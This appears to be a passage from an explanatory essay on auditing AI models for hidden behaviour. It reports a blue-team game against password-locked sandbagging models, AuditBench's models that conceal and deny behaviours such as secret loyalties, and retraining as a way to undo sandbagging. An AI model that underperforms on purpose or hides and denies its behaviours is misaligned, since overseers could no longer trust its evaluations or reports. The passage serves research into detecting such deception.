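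After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still worse than chance. In an easier trial game, simple methods had mostly worked.

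This was a small experiment with one blue team, and the red team deliberately trained the behaviour in, so a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried further techniques and found no strong evidence that they would have changed the outcome. They warn that success after the game would prove little anyway, for the same reason that Boeck's rediscovery of Heartbleed proved little.

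*AuditBench* tests concealment on a larger scale. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and most deny the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times, with up to ten guesses each time. Its success rate was 35.5 percent with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which uses another model to write varied passages for the model being examined to continue.

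The best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and received the weaker form of training against confession. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger form. The agent also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor would not.

Search can therefore succeed against weak concealment but often fails against strong concealment. Drawing on decades of malware analysis, Aonzo and colleagues recommend testing a model in several harnesses and reporting the worst result, treating a model's attempts to probe its surroundings as a warning sign, and retesting unpredictably after release.

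Testers of AI models can also retrain the model, an option a fuzzer did not have against xz. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance without the password. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for identifying it. Training on other tasks, where the models had not been hiding anything, did not help. A tester could therefore recover a skill that someone had thought to test for, but would have no correct answer to train on for a capability nobody had anticipated.
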